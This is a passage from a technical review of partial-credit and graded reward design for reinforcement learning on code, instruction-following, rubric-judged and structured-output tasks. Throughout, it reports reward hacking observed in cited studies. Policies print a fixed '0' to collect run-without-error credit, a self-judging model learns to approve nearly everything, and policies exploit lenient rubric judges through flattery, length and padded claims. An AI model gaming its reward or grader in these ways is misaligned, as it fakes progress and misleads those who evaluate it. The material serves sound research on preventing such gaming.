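Li and colleagues repeated the probe with one failed program at a time, on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some programs' updates made the correct program more likely and others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled. They describe this as a conflict within the group, but opposite effects can occur even under a perfect ranking. If every failed program has something in common with the correct one, every gᵢ is positive, and each program with a negative advantage makes the correct program less likely. The near-zero total is therefore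 better evidence about the ranking than the opposite effects are.

The probe could also miss an improvement, because a problem can have several correct solutions and the update might have raised the probability of a different one from the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Testing a single step also can't show the combined effect of hundreds. The pass-rate run did learn faster at the start, so some of its updates must have helped, perhaps in groups that already contained a full pass.

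### Wrong approaches that outscore fixable ones

One problem in the study is to take a grid of whole numbers and find, for each cell, the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. One sampled program used brute force, dividing enormous integers. This gives the right answers on small grids but takes too long on large ones. The program passed 84 percent of the tests before running out of time.

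A fast solution multiplies the product of everything before a cell by the product of everything after it, keeping only remainders along the way. A programmer starting from the brute-force program would have to discard its central idea to reach this solution. Li and colleagues judged another program in the same group a more useful starting point, even though it had a logical error and passed fewer tests.

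Suppose this second program passed 40 percent of the tests and the other two programs in the group each passed 62 percent. GRPO would then give the brute-force program an advantage of +1.41 and the more useful one −1.41. Training would make the dead end more likely and the promising attempt less likely.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program for the 392 problems with the correct one and identify what was wrong. They counted a failure as helpful if it was close to the correct program and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a shortcut that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow.

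For 318 of the problems, the group contained both harmful and helpful programs. In 116 of these groups (36.5 percent), the best harmful program had a higher pass rate than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

The first count is more informative. The best helpful program tied or led in the other 63.5 percent of groups, so the pass rate carries some information about which failures are promising, though not very reliably. The second count looks worse than it is because it includes any group with even one badly ranked pair. If a group had five programs of each kind and their advantages were positive or negative at random, it would contain such a pair about 94 percent of the time. Even a fairly good ranking could produce one in many groups.

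The second count also depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with GPT-5.4 as the judge and with three other versions of the instructions. The share of groups led by a harmful program stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 percent, but the share with a badly ranked pair ranged from 21.5 to 57.5 percent. The original instructions told the judge each program's pass rate, which could have influenced its labels. Without that information, DeepSeek-R1 found that a harmful program led 37.4 percent of groups, about the same as before.

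One bias remains in all of these variations. The judge compared each failure with a single correct program, so an attempt at a different but valid algorithm could count as harmful even if it was one line away from working.

### When a higher share does mean closer

A graded reward can help a policy that has no successes yet if, among failed outputs for the same prompt, those with higher shares are usually closer to a full solution. The share must also take enough different values to distinguish these outputs.

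Scores with too few possible values were a problem in program repair long before they were one for language models. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes GenProg, a tool that searches for patches to faulty programs and favours those that pass more tests. Often only one test reveals the bug, so no score lies between the broken program's and the repaired program's, and many different patches tie.

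*Agnostics* (2025) trained a model to write Lua programs and gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The model learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward. A correct program has to run without an error, but a program that does so by printing "0" is no closer to solving the problem.

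The unit tests in an ordinary coding problem fall between these cases. A program that handles most inputs correctly but forgets empty lists is probably one line from a full pass, so its high share reflects how close it is. The share is misleading when an unworkable approach can pass many tests, as brute force does when most test inputs are small.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a failure of the first kind. They had a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, add features to existing software. On one task that listed 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but defined two functions in the wrong place. This caused 16 of the 137 tests for the new feature to fail, leaving a share of 0.88. Fixing the program only required moving those two functions, whereas the brute-force program, with almost the same share (0.84), needed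 a new algorithm.

The example also shows that the share of tests passed can differ from the share of requirements met. The program missed one requirement in 20, or 5 percent, but failed 12 percent of the tests. If the tests had checked those functions only once, it would have failed less than 1 percent.

Most of the model's failures on this set of tasks were near misses. The median of 83 failed attempts passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature, and the ones that Mehta and colleagues read closely typically missed one or two requirements. A stronger model may fail more often by leaving something out and less often by choosing a hopeless approach. If so, the share of tests passed would be a better guide to how close an attempt is to success than it was for the small models. Training with a share-based reward, which fell to zero if the program broke existing features, improved the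 model on all six benchmarks tested. However, the main results include no run with a pass-fail reward, so they don't show whether partial credit caused the improvement. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

#### Two studies that favour partial credit

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from Li and colleagues'. Training with a pass-rate reward gave a score of 61.0 on a version of LiveCodeBench, against 59.2 with a pass-fail reward. But both runs lasted only 100 steps, and Li and colleagues also saw the pass-rate reward ahead early on, so it is unclear whether the lead in *Klear-Reasoner* would have survived longer training.

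The results of Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, are harder to reconcile with theirs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-2507, with three rewards and measured pass@1 on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems:

| Reward | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| Pass-fail | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Share | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Share squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

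Rewarding the share of tests passed beat pass-fail scoring by at least four points on both sets. Squaring the share, which makes the last few tests worth more than the first few, added about two more points.

Two features of the training may explain the difference. The checker ran the tests in order and counted only those passed before the first failure, so a program that failed the third of ten tests got 0.2 even if it would have passed the other seven. Nearly half of the training prompts also showed the model one of its own earlier programs and asked for a better one. In those cases, the 8 programs in a group may well share the earlier program's approach and differ mainly in how many of its bugs they fix, so a higher share probably does mean a program is closer to passing every test. Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation or compare the three rewards without the repair prompts.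 Each row also seems to be one training run. Still, a four-point gain on two sets of problems is good evidence that Li and colleagues' result doesn't hold for every way of training on code.

### Whole repositories, where doing nothing scores well

Li and colleagues studied short Python contest problems with models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. They used only algorithms that take their baseline from the group, so their results may not carry over to methods like PPO. They used the same training settings for both rewards, without tuning them for each. They listed full software projects as an open question.

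Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *CodeLift*, using a 30-billion-parameter model that fixed reported problems in real software. Some tests for each problem fail at the start and should pass once it is fixed. Usually many more tests already pass and are there to catch anything the change breaks. The pass rate counts every test equally.

Suppose a project has 100 tests that already pass and 5 new ones for the fix. A patch that changes nothing useful scores 100/105, or 0.952. A patch that makes 4 of the 5 new tests pass but breaks 5 old ones scores 99/105, or 0.943. The second patch gets the lower reward even though it does most of the requested work.

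With the plain pass rate as its reward, the model also seems to have learned mostly to avoid breaking things, and its performance collapsed early in training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress, and that 58.3 percent of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged.

Scoring the old and new tests separately and combining the two scores prevented the collapse, but that model solved about as many test problems as the pass-fail one, 34.5 percent compared with 34.6. A version that kept adjusting the weights of the tests and gave credit for good intermediate work reached 38.3 percent. So the ranking problem extends beyond small models and contest puzzles, but a better way of counting the tests may reduce it.

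### Testing the ranking on another task

A designer can check whether the share ranks failures well before committing to a long training run. The check needs a few hundred prompts, a group of outputs for each, and some measure of how far each failure is from a full solution:

1. Sample 16 outputs per prompt from the starting policy, and keep the groups in which nothing passes but the shares differ. These are the groups in which partial credit would be the only signal.
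2. Find at least one full solution for each prompt, from existing data or a stronger model. Several different solutions are better than one, because a failure may be close to only one of them.
3. Estimate how much work each failure needs to become a full solution, without looking at its share.
4. Within each group, compare every pair of failures that differ in both share and estimated work, and count how often the one with the higher share needs less work.

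If the answer is about 50 percent, the share is no better than a coin toss, and the designer should try a different measure of partial success or a pass-fail reward. The nearer it is to 100 percent, the stronger the case for partial credit. There is no established threshold between the two. The designer can also count how often the top-scoring failure in a group would need a complete rewrite, because training reinforces that output most. With 100 groups, the margin of error on a rate like Li and colleagues' 36.5 percent is about 9 percentage points either way.

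The third step is the difficult one, but a language model can do it with instructions like those Li and colleagues used. They gave their judge model the problem, the correct program and the failed one, and asked whether the two programs used the same core algorithm and whether a fix would take a small patch, moderate changes or a rewrite. The designer should also label a few dozen failures by hand to check whether the judge agrees.

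The designer can also test how close failed outputs are to success by trying to repair them. The designer gives each one to a capable model, allows a fixed number of attempts, and accepts only repairs that change a small part of the output. Without that limit, the model may ignore the failed output and write its own solution. For bricks, a program could search for the smallest number of bricks to move or replace.

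The gradient probe is the most direct test, because it measures what an update does to the policy and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of closeness. It requires access to the model's parameters and one trial update per group. It should also include the reworded-solution comparison, because otherwise a result near zero could mean only that the trial step was too small to have a measurable effect.

Whichever method the designer chooses, it makes sense to repeat the check during training. Early failures may be incomplete attempts that the share ranks quite well. A few hundred steps later, the policy may have found an approach, such as brute force, that passes most of the tests, and rewarding the share could then steer it away from a full solution.

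## Weighting the items, and judging those no program can check

The plain share gives every item equal weight, so when most items are easy, the easy ones decide most of the reward.

Suppose a programming problem has ten tests. The policy's programs pass each of nine easy tests 90 percent of the time and the one hard test only 5 percent of the time, so the average share passed is (9 × 0.90 + 0.05)/10, or 0.815. A program that passes only the nine easy tests scores 0.9, which is above the average, so training makes it more likely. Training also makes a program that passes the hard test and five easy ones less likely, because it scores only 0.6, even though the policy's programs almost never pass the hard test.

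Each test contributes separately to that program's advantage. Passing the hard test adds 0.095, and passing five easy tests adds another 0.05. But failing four tests that most programs pass subtracts 0.36, which leaves an advantage of −0.215.

Sometimes this is right, because the program may have passed the hard test by luck. But one small bug can also cause all four failures. In the task that Mehta and colleagues describe, two misplaced functions caused 16 failures.

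### Correcting for the number of easy tests

*Beyond Binary* calls this problem *cardinality bias*, because it depends on how many easy tests there are. The derivation starts from a reward that gives test k a weight wₖ:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Averaging this over a rollout group gives the baseline:

baseline = w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₘρₘ

Here ρₖ is the test's pass rate, the fraction of the group's programs that pass it. If n tests have the same weight w and pass rate ρ, together they add n × w × ρ to the baseline. Halving the weight of the easy tests therefore makes little difference when there are twenty times as many easy tests as hard ones.

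The bias appears when programs differ on the easy tests, because many small differences can then outweigh one success on a hard test. A large baseline alone does not cause this bias. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward and to the baseline, so that amount cancels when the baseline is subtracted.

Easy tests are very common in practice. For 53 percent of the programming problems in the TACO collection, Qwen3-8B had a pass rate above 0.8 on more than 90 percent of each problem's tests before any training.

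*Beyond Binary* proposes a training method called VeRPO, which sets the weights like this, leaving out a tiny constant:

wₖ = exp(−2ρₖ) / Nₖ

The numerator falls from 1 for a test that no program passes to 0.14 for a test that every program passes. Nₖ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. A test with exactly the same rate counts as 1, and others count for less the further away their rates are, following a bell curve whose width is half the standard deviation of the problem's pass rates.

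In the ten-test example, the width is about 0.13 and the two pass rates are 0.85 apart, so Nₖ is 9 for each easy test and 1 for the hard one. The nine easy tests together now weigh about as much as a single easy test would.

| | Plain share | Difficulty weights only | VeRPO weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each easy test | 0.100 | 0.165 | 0.018 |
| Weight of the hard test | 0.100 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
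| Baseline | 0.815 | 1.384 | 0.194 |
| Advantage with nine easy tests passed | +0.085 | +0.104 | −0.029 |
| Advantage with the hard test and five easy ones passed | −0.215 | +0.347 | +0.803 |

Difficulty weights are enough to reverse the ranking here, but they can fail when there are more easy tests. *Beyond Binary* gives an example with 100 easy tests, each with a pass rate of 0.95, and ten hard ones, each with a pass rate of 0.20. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. With difficulty weights alone, the first program still scores higher, at about 13.5 to the second's 10.8. With VeRPO's weights, the first scores 0.14 and the second 0.41.

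These weights can also reward a program that doesn't solve the problem. In the ten-test example, a program that passes only the hard test has an advantage of +0.711. If the correct output for that test is "0", a program that always prints "0" would get that advantage. A full pass scores only 0.073 more than passing the hard test and five easy ones.

VeRPO therefore adds a pass-fail term worth 0.95 for a full pass on the first attempt, 0.95² on the second, and so on. With this term, a full pass on the first attempt scores about 1.02 more than the program with six passes.

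### What the weights achieved

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, with ten responses per problem. In one version the model got a single attempt, and in the other it got up to four and saw the test results after each. VeRPO calculates the pass rates from the current group, so a test loses weight as the policy learns to pass it.

VeRPO beat pass-fail GRPO across six benchmarks by an average of 1.26 points with one attempt and 3.12 points with four. The largest lead with four attempts was 8.83 points, on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, gained 3.53 points on average. Calculating the weights added less than 0.02 percent to training time.

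The ablations, all with up to four attempts, separate the parts of the reward:

| Graded term | Pass-fail term | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| None | VeRPO's | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Plain share | None | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| Difficulty weights only | None | 35.2 | 30.3 |
| VeRPO weights | None | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Plain share | VeRPO's | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| Difficulty weights only | VeRPO's | 35.1 | 30.6 |
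| VeRPO weights | VeRPO's | 40.4 | 33.1 |

The plain share did worse than pass-fail when it was the whole reward, but better when combined with a pass-fail term. Correcting for the number of similar tests helped in every comparison.

Only part of the Codeforces gain came from partial credit. With just its pass-fail term, VeRPO scored 3.1 points more than standard GRPO, probably because that term favours early success and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Adding the graded term raised the score by another 5.8 points. Each row seems to report a single training run, so small differences between rows may be noise.

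#### Why difficulty weights failed elsewhere

With the difficulty weights that Li and colleagues tried, their main model reached 40.4 percent pass@1 and 55.3 percent pass@16, no better than with the pass-fail reward.

Li and colleagues estimated difficulty before training, from how often three models passed each test. Within each problem, they labelled roughly a third of the tests easy, a third medium and a third hard. This can produce odd labels when nearly all the tests are easy. If the nine easy tests in the example had slightly different pass rates, two would count as hard, although programs pass them almost 90 percent of the time. The labels also stayed fixed while the policy improved. They call their version a best-effort approximation of the reward used for the model MiMo, because its developers hadn't published the details.

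The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues did not correct for the number of similar tests or use a separate pass-fail term. In VeRPO's ablations, difficulty weights without those two additions did better than pass-fail rewards on Codeforces but slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. Li and colleagues also gave the model one attempt per problem, and VeRPO's lead was small in that setting.

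Allowing several attempts may make partial credit more useful, because when a program passes the hard test, the model can fix its easy mistakes on the next try. The repair prompts that Fu and colleagues used may have helped for the same reason. But neither group trained with the other's weights, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Neither group measured whether weighting corrects the ranking of failures, either. It might for brute-force programs, which tend to fail exactly the large-input tests that other programs also often fail.

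### Using weights to set priorities

Designers also use weights to say which qualities matter most. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can backfire. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn descriptions of business procedures into flow charts.

A program scored each chart on 38 measures. Sixteen check whether the chart follows the rules of the notation (syntax), 15 estimate how easy it is to read, and seven compare its content with a reference chart. The reward is a weighted sum of the three group averages, so a group doesn't count more just because it has more measures. With equal weights, content makes up a third of the reward, whereas a plain average of all 38 measures would give it only 18 percent.

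The study covered 48 configurations: two models, with and without imitation training first, six rewards, and with and without a grammar that restricts the output. Three of the rewards gave one quality three times the weight of each of the others. These are the results for Llama after imitation training, without the grammar:

| Training | Syntax | Readability | Content | Valid charts out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
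| Imitation only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Triple weight on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Triple weight on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Triple weight on content | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

The scores are averages over valid charts only. Tripling the weight on syntax led to the worst syntax of all, because the policy collapsed into producing similar, poor charts regardless of the description.

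The syntax-weighted reward didn't favour those charts. It gives valid charts from the equal-weights policy an average of 0.86, but valid charts from the policy trained on it average only 0.68, so the training failed to maximise that reward. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the four charts in a group differed too little in syntax, which made the advantages mostly noise, but they didn't test this.

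Qwen didn't collapse in this way, but the weights still didn't work as intended. Extra weight on syntax left syntax unchanged, and extra weight on content slightly lowered the content score. Extra weight on readability improved readability but made syntax worse.

The study recommends equal weights by default, but its results show that they aren't always safe. Two of the six rewards used equal weights and were mathematically identical, though computed by separate code. After imitation training, Llama's syntax scores under these two rewards were 0.926 and 0.869. Without imitation training, they were 0.664 and 0.839, and the run that scored 0.664 matched the collapse under the syntax-weighted reward almost exactly on all three qualities. Both models also got their best syntax scores without imitation training under the content-weighted reward. Each configuration had only one training run, so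 some of the apparent effect of the weights could be chance.

Equal weights also failed for Qwen when invalid charts scored 0 instead of −1. The model then produced nearly the same simple chart for every description. Its syntax scores were about 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so designers should look at the spread of each score as well as its average. Rombach and colleagues think the −1 penalty normally prevents this collapse because different descriptions need different charts to be valid. That explanation is doubtful, since 104 of the 105 charts from the collapsed policy were valid.

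### Letting a model judge the items

No program can reliably check whether an answer explains a diagnosis clearly. For items like this, designers often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to assess whether the output meets each item on a checklist.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft-SVeRL* on instructions that a program can check, so that they could measure the judge's mistakes. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn each of 56,339 prompts into a list of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. During training, the judge received the prompt, the response and one question at a time. The reward was the share of questions the judge answered with yes.

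Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, initially scored 73.9 on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with checkable instructions. Training it with a 20-billion-parameter judge raised the score to 84.2, and a 120-billion-parameter judge raised it to 85.0. Training with the rule-based checker instead of a judge raised it to 88.9.

The quality of the checklist mattered about as much as the quality of the judge. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the score was 75.1 when the starting model had written the checklists, 82.4 when DeepSeek-R1 had written them, and 85.9 when the items were the true constraints. When the starting model judged using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the score didn't improve.

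If the model that writes a checklist splits one requirement into three questions, the plain share counts that requirement three times. Dash and colleagues list such splitting among the common faults of checklists, along with questions that combine two requirements and questions about things the user never asked for.

#### What judge errors do to the share

Let p be the probability that the judge accepts an item that the response satisfies, and q the probability that it rejects one that the response fails. Then:

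average judged share = (1 − q) + (p + q − 1) × true share

Dash and colleagues measured p = 0.873 and q = 0.717 for the smaller judge. On average, a response that satisfies no constraints therefore scores 0.28, and one that satisfies all of them scores 0.87. GRPO's advantage calculation removes this shift and compression, but not the random errors in individual scores.

Those errors matter most for near misses. Suppose one response satisfies all eight items, another satisfies seven, and the judge's errors are independent. The perfect response then scores higher about 53 percent of the time, the two tie about 26 percent of the time, and the near miss scores higher about 20 percent of the time.

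A single verdict on the whole response can be even less reliable. Judging this way, the same judge accepted only 47.7 percent of fully correct responses and 33.8 percent of incorrect ones. At those rates, a fully correct response would beat an incorrect one in only 32 percent of comparisons, and about half would be ties. The judge probably accepts near misses more often than other failures, so a correct response would beat a near miss even less often.

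Dash and colleagues also proved when a checklist gives a policy update closer to the ideal pass-fail update than a single verdict does. For a fully correct response, it is enough that the judge accepts satisfied items at least as often as it accepts correct responses. For a failed response with K items and a true share of s, this condition is enough:

(1 − q + (p + q − 1)s)² + 1/(4K) ≤ the chance that a single verdict accepts a failed response

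With the measured rates and eight items, the condition holds only when s is below about 0.46. For a response that satisfies seven of the eight, the squared term alone is 0.64, above 0.338, so the checklist update is further from the pass-fail ideal, and adding items can't fix that. The theorem assumes independent errors and the same baseline for both methods, so it describes GRPO only roughly.

The checklist is therefore better for recognising good responses, but it gives near misses too much reward. Training with the checklist produced a higher score than training with a single verdict when the judge was the smaller model (84.2 against 80.8), and a slightly lower one when it was the larger model (85.0 against 85.6).

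#### When the policy judges itself

Dash and colleagues also had the policy judge its own responses, which removes the need for a second model. Training can then raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, without improving the responses. In a run without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps as the model learned to answer yes to almost everything when judging.

To prevent this, they kept training the model to judge, using examples with known answers and recent responses on which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalised yes votes on some of the items in responses that had failed overall. With eight votes per item, the score reached 77.0 after 100 steps, a much smaller gain than with a separate judge.

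### How policies exploit a judge

A separate judge can't become more lenient during training, but the policy can learn which mistakes the judge makes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and science questions graded with *rubrics*, checklists whose items, called criteria, can have different weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three more capable models check the judge's verdicts.

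Every 25 training steps, they calculated what fraction of the judge's newly accepted criteria all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this fraction rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise.

Part of that rise may come from the judge's random mistakes rather than exploitation. Once real improvement slows, these mistakes make up more of the newly accepted criteria, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. But other results point to exploitation. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the checkers' scores had levelled off, and on a separate medical benchmark, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

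Measuring the judge's accuracy only before training would have understated the problem. On the untrained model's responses, just 10 percent of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 20 percent of its science verdicts were wrong approvals. Designers should repeat the measurement during training on the policy's latest outputs.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met into three groups. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out. In the other 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

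Criteria with several parts reintroduce partial credit in a worse form, because the judge gives full credit for an item the response only partly meets. Splitting each criterion into separate items should help, as long as the designer also divides its weight among them.

Policies can also exploit a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long answers among the known tricks, and describes how to study them by building known biases into a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. That may not help much if the judge accepts any criterion that is half met. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

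Even an accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that an answer can meet by mentioning something, and a policy can satisfy more of those by adding more claims. None of the criteria in the data had a negative weight, which would have rewarded the policy for avoiding a fault. Adding criteria against false or irrelevant claims might reduce the problem, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

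## Combining graded scores with hard conditions

Weights change how much each item adds to the reward, but they don't add a separate reward for satisfying every item. A table with a share of 0.97 still gets nearly as much reward as a connected one. To change that, the designer has to put the pass-fail condition back into the reward alongside the graded score.

Let s be the share and let P be 1 if every item passes and 0 otherwise. Let q be a score between 0 and 1 for some other quality, such as how well the shape matches. The common designs treat a near miss very differently:

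| Design | Reward | Near miss (s = 0.97) | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share alone | s | 0.97 | 1 |
| Gate | P × q | 0 | q |
| Bonus | s + b × P | 0.97 | 1 + b |
| Ceiling | 1 if P = 1, otherwise c × s | 0.97c | 1 |
| Ordered stages | A set amount for the last stage reached | That amount | 1 |
| Multiplication | s × q | 0.97q | q |
| Adjusted penalty | s − λ × (1 − P) | 0.97 − λ | 1 |

The bonus, the ceiling and the penalty are equivalent designs. Dividing the bonus reward by 1 + b turns it into a ceiling with c = 1/(1 + b), and the reward's scale doesn't affect GRPO updates. A penalty of λ for failing differs from a bonus of λ for passing only by a constant, which the baseline removes. If the reward has no other terms, a bonus of 1, a ceiling of 0.5 and a penalty of 1 therefore train the policy in the same way.

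### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose the reward contains w × s + b × P along with other terms. Completing a structure that has a share of s raises this part by w(1 − s) + b. If the repair lowers the other terms by L, it pays off only when:

b > L − w(1 − s)

If a 200-voxel target has 6 loose voxels that only a bridge of 20 extra voxels can connect, the bridge lowers the IoU from 1 to 200/220. This reduces STABLE's shape term, 5 × IoU, by 0.455. With w = 2 and s = 0.97, connecting the loose voxels raises the graded part by only 0.06, so the bonus b must be more than 0.395. Without a bonus, w would have to be above 15, and connectivity would then dominate the shape term for every structure, including badly broken ones.

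Like a pass-fail connectivity term, a bonus can reward deletion. With b = 0.4, deleting the 6 loose voxels raises the total by 0.31, while building the bridge raises it by less than 0.01. A larger bonus doesn't help, because it raises both totals equally. The designer can instead give the bonus only if the structure is connected and fills every required voxel.

The bonus also affects which outputs training reinforces. In a group with shares of 1, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.3, scoring by share alone gives both near misses a positive advantage of 0.54. A bonus of 0.64 reduces that advantage to zero. With a bonus of 1, the advantages are +1.55, −0.15, −0.15 and −1.25, so training makes the near misses less likely. VeRPO's pass-fail term, worth up to 0.95, is a bonus of this kind. But the bonus changes nothing in a group with no full pass, so it can't help a policy produce its first one.

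### Floor plans: a gate in front of two graded scores

Lara and colleagues made one constraint a hard condition and graded another. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write floor plans as JSON that gives the corners of every room. Each request specifies the room sizes, the total area and which rooms should connect. The training data came from RPLAN, a collection of 80,788 real plans of buildings in Asia.

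After imitation training, the model followed the requests fairly well but still drew rooms that overlapped. The GRPO stage therefore gave a reward of 0 to any plan that was unreadable or had overlapping rooms. Every other plan earned the average of two scores:

- **Connectivity:** 1 if the links between rooms match the request exactly, and less for each kind of mismatch.
- **Area:** 1 − |A − A*|/A*, but never below 0, where A is the plan's total area and A* is the requested one.

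A plan with a connectivity score of 0.9 and an area 5 percent too large earns 0.925. If two of its bedrooms overlap by a few centimetres, it earns nothing.

Lara and colleagues added the area score later. When they rewarded only connectivity, the model shrank the rooms until the links were correct, regardless of the requested sizes.

For each test, they left one room count out of training and then gave the model 1,000 requests with that count. They had the model draw ten plans per request and kept the one with the smallest overlapping area, breaking ties by the fewest connectivity mistakes. They counted these mistakes as the edit distance to the requested graph.

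| Rooms | Plans with overlap, before GRPO | After | Mean connectivity mistakes, before GRPO | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 14% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 23% | 9% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 37% | 13% | 0.41 | 0.15 |

Both the gated constraint and the graded one improved quickly, and the best model was usually the first one evaluated, after 100 steps. But the error in individual room sizes rose by one to three percentage points, perhaps because the reward checked only the total area.

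All these figures are better than they would be for a single plan because they use the best of ten. With one plan per eight-room request, the trained model's plans had overlaps 26 percent of the time and averaged 1.89 connectivity mistakes. The paper's headline result is 94 percent fewer mistakes than HouseDiffusion, an earlier system with a published average of 2.5. With a single plan per request, the reduction would be about 24 percent.

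The selection results also show that the model nearly always fails on some requests. All ten plans had an overlap for 13 percent of requests, and all hundred did for 10 percent. If every plan had the same independent 26 percent chance of an overlap, all ten would overlap in only about one in 700,000 requests. If the training data contained requests like these, the gate would have given every plan a zero in most of their groups of four, and the model would have learned nothing from those groups. Lara and colleagues didn't train a version that graded the overlap, so it isn't known whether that would have helped.

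### What a failure may earn

Rewards with ordered stages need a low ceiling on failures, because the early stages are often easy to reach without attempting the task. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, noticed that about a quarter of the failed programs in their tests printed nothing. They designed a reward that rises in stages:

| Stage reached | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
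| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The total reward is 0.6 times the functional reward plus 0.4 times a security score, which is 1 if a scanner finds no risky code. A one-line program that prints "0" gets a functional reward of 0.6 and a security score of 1, so its total reward is 0.76.

Suppose a genuine attempt passes every test 10 percent of the time, prints a wrong answer 50 percent of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average functional reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48, so the policy does better by printing "0", which earns 0.6. In *Agnostics*, a reward of 0.2 for running without an error led to this behaviour. If the designer scales down the rewards for all stages before the first passed test by the same factor, the genuine attempt earns more on average once printing a wrong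 answer is worth less than about 0.27.

In a pilot, Sijwali and Saha tested four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 problems each. After imitation training alone, 45 percent of the programs parsed and none passed a test. Two of the versions trained with reinforcement learning did worse, with 15 and 25 percent parsing. The fourth version continued training from the 15 percent version, reached 60 percent, and passed at least one test on one problem. Sijwali and Saha list a comparison with a pass-fail reward as future work.

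The reported average rewards don't fit the stages either. Every program passed the security scan, which alone is worth 0.40. If 45 percent of the programs parsed, the stages should have added at least 0.05, but the reported average for the imitation model is 0.40. The figures fit a reward that counted only passed tests, so the pilot is weak evidence for or against the stages.

*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) leaves a much wider gap between failure and success. Its released checker for C++ programs gives +1 for a confirmed pass, or +0.975 if the response has a minor formatting error. Incomplete programs score between −1 and 0, depending on how many checks they pass. The paper also describes a simpler reward for an exercise with twelve checks, where each check adds or subtracts one-twelfth. A program that passes eleven of them earns 0.83 under the simpler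 reward but at most 0 under the released checker.

Under GRPO, the best response in a group of failures gets a positive advantage whether its reward is −0.1 or 0.9, so the minus sign has no effect of its own. The gap between failing and passing rewards matters only in groups that also contain a pass. The paper's experiments used several versions of the reward but didn't test the effect of this gap.

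Another option is to reduce the partial credit when the final answer is wrong. In *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu and Xie (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems by writing a Python function for each step. A readable solution earns:

- up to 0.25 for correct format
- up to 1.80 for functions that run and pass their tests, reduced to a quarter if the final answer is wrong
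- 0.75 if the program's output matches the answer that the model reports
- 1.50 if that answer is correct

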